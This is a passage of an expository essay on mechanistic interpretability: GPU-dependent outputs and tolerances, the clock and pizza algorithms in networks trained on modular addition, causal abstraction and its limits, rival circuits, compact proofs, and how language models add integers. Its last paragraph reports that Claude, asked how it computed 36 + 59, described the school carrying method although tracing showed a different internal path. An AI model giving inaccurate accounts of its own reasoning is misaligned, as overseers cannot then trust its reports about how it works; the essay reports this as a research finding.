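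To define this function, one has to list everything that affects the output, including the chip, the library version and perhaps the batch size, and it's easy to miss something. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's software inserts the current date into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts seemed to give different results on different GPUs only because the date had changed.

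The same weights compute a different exact bit-level function on each type of machine, so none of these functions can count as the function of the model in general. Repeatability doesn't make one of them correct. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) considers two implementations that each always reproduce their own results but disagree with each other. The flawed Pentium also reproduced its results exactly, including those that were wrong by the written standard.

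The remaining candidate is the family of all functions that stay within a tolerance of the formula. This fits the definition of realising a function that we used for the adder, and it allows different GPUs to run the same model. *TAO* (2025) describes a system that uses this idea to check calculations done on other people's computers. The system accepts a result if each operation's output lies within that operation's error range, and it traces any dispute between two parties to a single operation. Yuan and colleagues' data suggest how wide the tolerance might have to be. For the DeepSeek model on AIME, the standard deviation of the chosen token's probability across setups on the A100 was about 0.4 percentage points in BF16 and 0.07 in FP16.

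A tolerance for error in the probabilities can't be applied to the text, because the difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" isn't a small numerical error. If every machine's probabilities are within ε of the formula's, the machines are guaranteed to choose the same token only if the formula's top two probabilities are more than 2ε apart. The model therefore realises the function from texts to next tokens only on texts where the gap is that large, just as the comparator realised the step function only outside a band around its threshold. To guarantee the same long answer on every machine, the gap has to be that large at every token.

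Someone who cares only about final answers can apply the tolerance to those instead. A teacher who wants to know, to within a few percentage points, how many of the 500 MATH500 problems the DeepSeek model solves can treat the twelve setups as equivalent, although they almost never produced the same text. A court that has to establish exactly what a model told a particular user can't treat them as equivalent.

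## A network trained to add modulo 113: function and algorithm

Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. A network that does this has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can test it on all of them, whereas nobody can test a language model on every possible text.

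In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of these pairs. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised them but still got most other pairs wrong. It began to answer the others correctly only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

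The finished network gets every pair right. The loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right answer, and the average loss on the pairs outside the training set was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The total over about 8,900 such pairs is roughly 0.002. A single wrong answer would have added at least 0.69, because the right answer could then have had a probability of at most one half. The total is also small enough that the right answer must have had a probability of at least 99.7% for every one of these pairs, so rounding differences between GPUs are far too small to change any of the network's answers on them. Every possible pair has been tried, so there is none left on which the network might turn out to compute a variant like quus.

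This settles the function but not the algorithm, since a stored table with 12,769 rows would give the same answers.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the input a becomes the angle 2πka/113. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 lie in order around a circle, while with k = 14, consecutive numbers are 14 places apart.

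If w stands for 2πk/113, the network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. Every other answer scores less. The network computes this score for several frequencies, adds up the scores for each c, and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total. Researchers call this the clock algorithm because adding angles resembles moving the hand of a clock.

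### Why the network needs several frequencies

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough. Since 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 places the 113 possible answers at 113 different, evenly spaced points on the circle. The wrong answer closest to the right one is 1/113 of a turn away, so its score is

cos(2π/113) ≈ 1 − ½(2π/113)² ≈ 0.9985.

The right answer therefore scores higher than the wrong one by only 0.0015 of the wave's amplitude. If each score could be off by 0.0008 of the amplitude, the wrong answer might score higher.

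Adding frequencies helps because the highest-scoring wrong answers differ from one frequency to another. For k = 14, they are 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one place short of a full turn. For k = 35, an answer 8 away lies almost exactly on the opposite side of the circle. The table shows the scores for the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network, if all five count equally.

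| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The right answer scores 5, and the highest score for a wrong answer is 2.59, at a distance of 16, so the margin is 2.41. A single frequency with an amplitude of 5 would have a margin of 0.008, about 300 times smaller. With five frequencies, every score can be wrong by as much as 1.2 and the right answer will still have the highest score.

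McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that randomly chosen frequencies usually work too. According to their formula, six random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 90% chance of giving a margin above 10% of the right answer's score. For a modulus a hundred times as large, nine are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that the frequencies a network ends up with depend on its random starting weights. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their training four times from different starting weights, each network used three or four frequencies, and the sets differed.

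### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can read every weight in this network, so they can look for the waves directly. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same wave. Nanda and colleagues found that the numbers the network uses to represent its inputs contain only six of the 56 to any noticeable extent, and that later parts of the network rely on five of those. The weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores consist almost entirely of the cosines and sines of those five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. The patterns that these weights pick out in the neurons' outputs closely match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explain 93% to 98% of the variance.

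A pattern in the weights might still play no part in producing the answer, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten cosine and sine patterns from the neurons' outputs, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

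They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores and has a lower loss than the network itself (4.7 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁷). The remaining 5% may be left over from the earlier memorising, which would explain why removing it helps. But a 95% fit does not rule out a different formula.

### The pizza algorithm

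Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a formula in networks that add modulo 59. The clock algorithm has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. In some networks, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could only add the points for a and b. These networks still learned modular addition, by finding the point halfway between those two points.

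On a clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line through the centre, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 11 and 5, which also add up to 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

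In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The score for answer c is then approximately

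|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on c. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, so the factor is never zero and both formulas give the same answer. But modulo 59 the factor can fall to 0.027, and even a slight error can then change the answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Several circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

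To distinguish the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, and divided that by how much it varies overall. In a pizza network the difference largely determines the score, so this ratio should be low. It was 0.17 in their typical pizza network and 0.85 in their typical clock network. They also trained a series of networks with increasingly flexible attention and saw a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms, and about two thirds of the one-layer transformers did not arrange the numbers in clean circles.

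Comparing each formula with the scores is a weaker test, because the two formulas give similar scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in scores that follow the other exactly. This figure follows from the pizza formula's extra factor, |cos t|, which averages 2/π and whose square averages ½. The share of variance explained is therefore (2/π)²/½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81. By the same calculation, each formula would explain 95% of the variance in scores exactly halfway between clock and pizza. Nanda and colleagues reported fits between 93% and 98%, which rule out a pure pizza network but not a mixture.

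### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference between clock and pizza is smaller than it seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of trained networks. In a clock network, these inputs should lie on the rim of a circle. But in both the clock network and the pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, they filled a disc, as midpoints do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock does not arise naturally, and that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm.

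This is good evidence about the first layer, but it doesn't explain the difference between 0.17 and 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores. The neurons may receive midpoints and then remove most of the dependence on a − b. The results also depend on how the network receives its inputs. When it receives a and b side by side rather than added together, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find a doughnut-shaped surface instead of the disc, and the neurons respond about equally strongly whatever the difference a − b. This fits the results in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where networks with separate weights for the two numbers had ratios between 0.976 and 0.990.

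McCracken and colleagues compare both the clock and the pizza with the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find an unknown number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency still gives high scores to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle. For k = 14, these include the right answer and those 8 and 16 away. The sets differ between frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly in all of them. McCracken and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out this one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

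Whether clock and pizza are the same algorithm therefore depends on how finely we describe the steps.

| What we compare | Clock | Pizza | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to each pair | a + b modulo n | a + b modulo n | Yes |
| How several frequencies single out one answer | Each favours a set of answers | Each favours a set of answers | Yes |
| Right answer's score at one frequency | Always 1 | Between 0.027 and 1 (modulo 59) | No |
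| How a and b are combined | Multiplication | Averaging and absolute values | No |

At a chosen level of detail, two descriptions are different algorithms if their predicted values for some step differ by more than a set tolerance. If a description fits a network when it explains 90% of the variance, a pure clock network does not fit the pizza description, but a network halfway between the two fits both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes a tolerance in its definition of an interpretation, which counts as faithful if its output stays within a stated distance η of the network's. This tolerance applies only to the output, so we also need one for the intermediate steps to distinguish clock from pizza.

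The choice of coordinates can also hide an algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo 113 do so by adding exponents. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. If we arrange the numbers by their exponents, the networks use only a few frequencies. Researchers had previously arranged the numbers in an order that made the networks seem to use nearly all frequencies, and they took this to mean that multiplication needs a less orderly method than addition.

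### Swapping internal states between runs

A good fit shows only that an internal state varies as it would under the algorithm. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it also requires that changing that state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

Suppose a network receives four symbols and has to output "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "no" otherwise. We suspect that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test this, we run it on A, A, B, C, where only the first pair matches, so the output should be "no". We also run it on D, E, F, F, where only the last pair matches. We then copy the state that is supposed to represent whether the first pair matches from the second run into the first. If the suspected algorithm is right, both pairs now count as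 not matching, and the output should change to "yes".

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The test requires the square to commute even for states that the experimenter has altered. Accepting a score below 100% introduces a tolerance, but it limits how often the output may be wrong, whereas the voltage adder's tolerance limited how far off the output may be. The score also has to be compared with guessing, which gives about 50% on a yes-or-no task, so a score of 80% on such a task is less impressive than it sounds.

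A single neuron seldom corresponds to a single step of an algorithm, so researchers usually look for a combination of neurons that does. In a common method, distributed alignment search, a program learns how to rotate the network's internal coordinates so that a few of the new coordinates represent that step. The experimenter then swaps only those coordinates.

### When the mapping does the work

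A rotation is a linear mapping, so it can only add up the neurons' values with fixed weights. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, almost any network implements almost any algorithm for the task it solves.

Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task and that the possible inputs can be listed. It also assumes that no two inputs lead to the same state in any layer, that every layer has states leading to every possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Because different inputs always lead to different states, each layer's state identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's value at each step from the state and label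 the state with it. After a swap, the mapping can translate the new labels back into some state from which the network produces the required output.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The task is to name the recipient, Juana. Their algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then chooses the other person. With a complicated mapping, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. They also matched it to two small trained models that never learned to solve the task. With linear mappings, only a fully trained model that could solve the task came close to a perfect match.

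Putnam's argument about the rock relied on the same freedom to label states afterwards. The closest parallel to the new result is Chalmers's device that records all its inputs. Putnam's labels covered a single run, but the new result goes further because Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on inputs they had not used to find them. The untrained models must therefore have got their apparent ability from the mapping, which had itself learned to solve the task. Wolpert and Korbel's rule that a mapping should not involve serious computation would exclude such a mapping.

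The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. One algorithm in the matching task copies the first symbol and works everything out at the end. Even the complicated mappings scored only about 50% for this algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues think their mapping was too small. They also found that simpler mappings become good enough as training progresses, so the complexity of the mapping carries information about the network. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

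Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the choice of mapping is tied to which interventions on a system may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. There is then no special reason to take seriously a mapping that relies on arbitrary interventions. They note that neuroscientists also usually use only linear mappings, although some consider these too permissive and others too restrictive. Small networks trained on simple tasks sometimes use non-linear representations, but Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

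Another reason to begin with linear mappings is that neurons take weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer can immediately use any quantity that a linear mapping can find. In the modulo 113 network, the final weights extract cos(w(a + b)) from the neurons this way. The argument is weaker for earlier layers, because the rest of the network can extract information that a single weighted sum would miss. Linearity is therefore a reasonable default, but it has to be checked for each network.

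### Several explanations for one network

Limiting the mappings doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They searched it for circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections that reproduce the behaviour on their own, and found many that made no errors. The same circuit often had several consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They then tested two different algorithms for XOR by swapping internal states. Both scored 100%, each in several places in the network.

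Part of the reason is probably that XOR has only four inputs. A group of neurons therefore takes at most four different states in ordinary runs, and there are many ways to sort four states into 0s and 1s. This is the computational indeterminacy of Shagrir's gate on a larger scale. Large networks may not have as many explanations, because they have far more inputs on which a wrong explanation can fail.

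Later work finds the problem in large networks too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits with little overlap that all reproduce the behaviour within a tolerance ε. This happens because a network with a large margin gives the same answer even if its internal values change somewhat. The margin protects the network from errors, but it also makes it harder to tell from the answers how the network works. The modulo 113 network is a simple case. In exact arithmetic, each of its five frequencies picks the right answer for every pair, so any one of them would pass as a complete explanation if we checked only the answers. The loss is a better test because it rises when any of the five is missing.

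*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that different circuits may be parts of a single mechanism, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the rival circuits it measured were not interchangeable.

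Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a unique explanation at all. If we only want to predict or control a network, we can use any explanation that does this reliably, but that isn't enough to establish where the network stores a certain quantity. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where each of the algorithm's variables is located.

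### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can also help to prove that a network is accurate. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The simplest program runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes longer as the number of inputs grows. A program that uses an explanation of how the network works can be much faster, because it only has to check the weights.

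One explanation of the modulo 113 network might be that every score is the sum of five equal cosines, in which case the right answer's score exceeds every other by at least 2.41. If a program could show from the weights that every score is within 1.2 of this formula, it would prove all 12,769 answers right without running the network. If the explanation were wrong, the scores would differ more from the formula and the program could guarantee less. Gross and colleagues therefore propose judging how faithful an explanation is by the accuracy the program can guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds the length of the proof as a measure of the explanation's simplicity.

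Unlike a score from swapping states, a guarantee of this kind holds for the worst case. It is hard to obtain because an explanation always leaves out many small, irregular parts of the weights, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push a score in the same wrong direction. Gross and colleagues name the accumulation of such errors as a key obstacle. Later researchers obtained useful guarantees for networks that do modular addition and related operations, and found that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main difficulty with larger networks is that people have had to write these proofs by hand.

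Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate part of this work. Their programs search for circuits that provably agree with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs, not only on tested examples. Such a proof can show that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other circuits that would also pass.

### How language models add ordinary integers

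Language models also learn to add, but nobody can test them on every input. Numbers of up to five digits form ten billion pairs, and there is no largest number a user may type. Researchers are therefore less certain about which function these models compute and which algorithm they use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a kind of helix. A helix circles like the clock but also moves steadily forward, so it can represent both a number's remainder and its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm, combining the helices for a and b to obtain the one for a + b. Interventions on the models' internal states support this account.

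*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language-model arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule. One neuron, for example, favours results such as 5, 05 and 005, while others favour results within a certain range. The two accounts may be more compatible than their titles suggest. A rule about a result's last digits selects a set of candidates much as one turn of a circle does, and a rule about its range selects them by size. If so, the disagreement is similar to the one between clock and pizza, and depends partly on whether we describe single neurons or groups of them.

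*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to work out which month comes six months after August, even though the months repeat in a cycle of twelve. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers.

Asking a model how it adds is not a reliable way to find out. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude works out 36 + 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the result while another determined its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. That method realises the same function, so no one could tell from the correct answer that the description was wrong.
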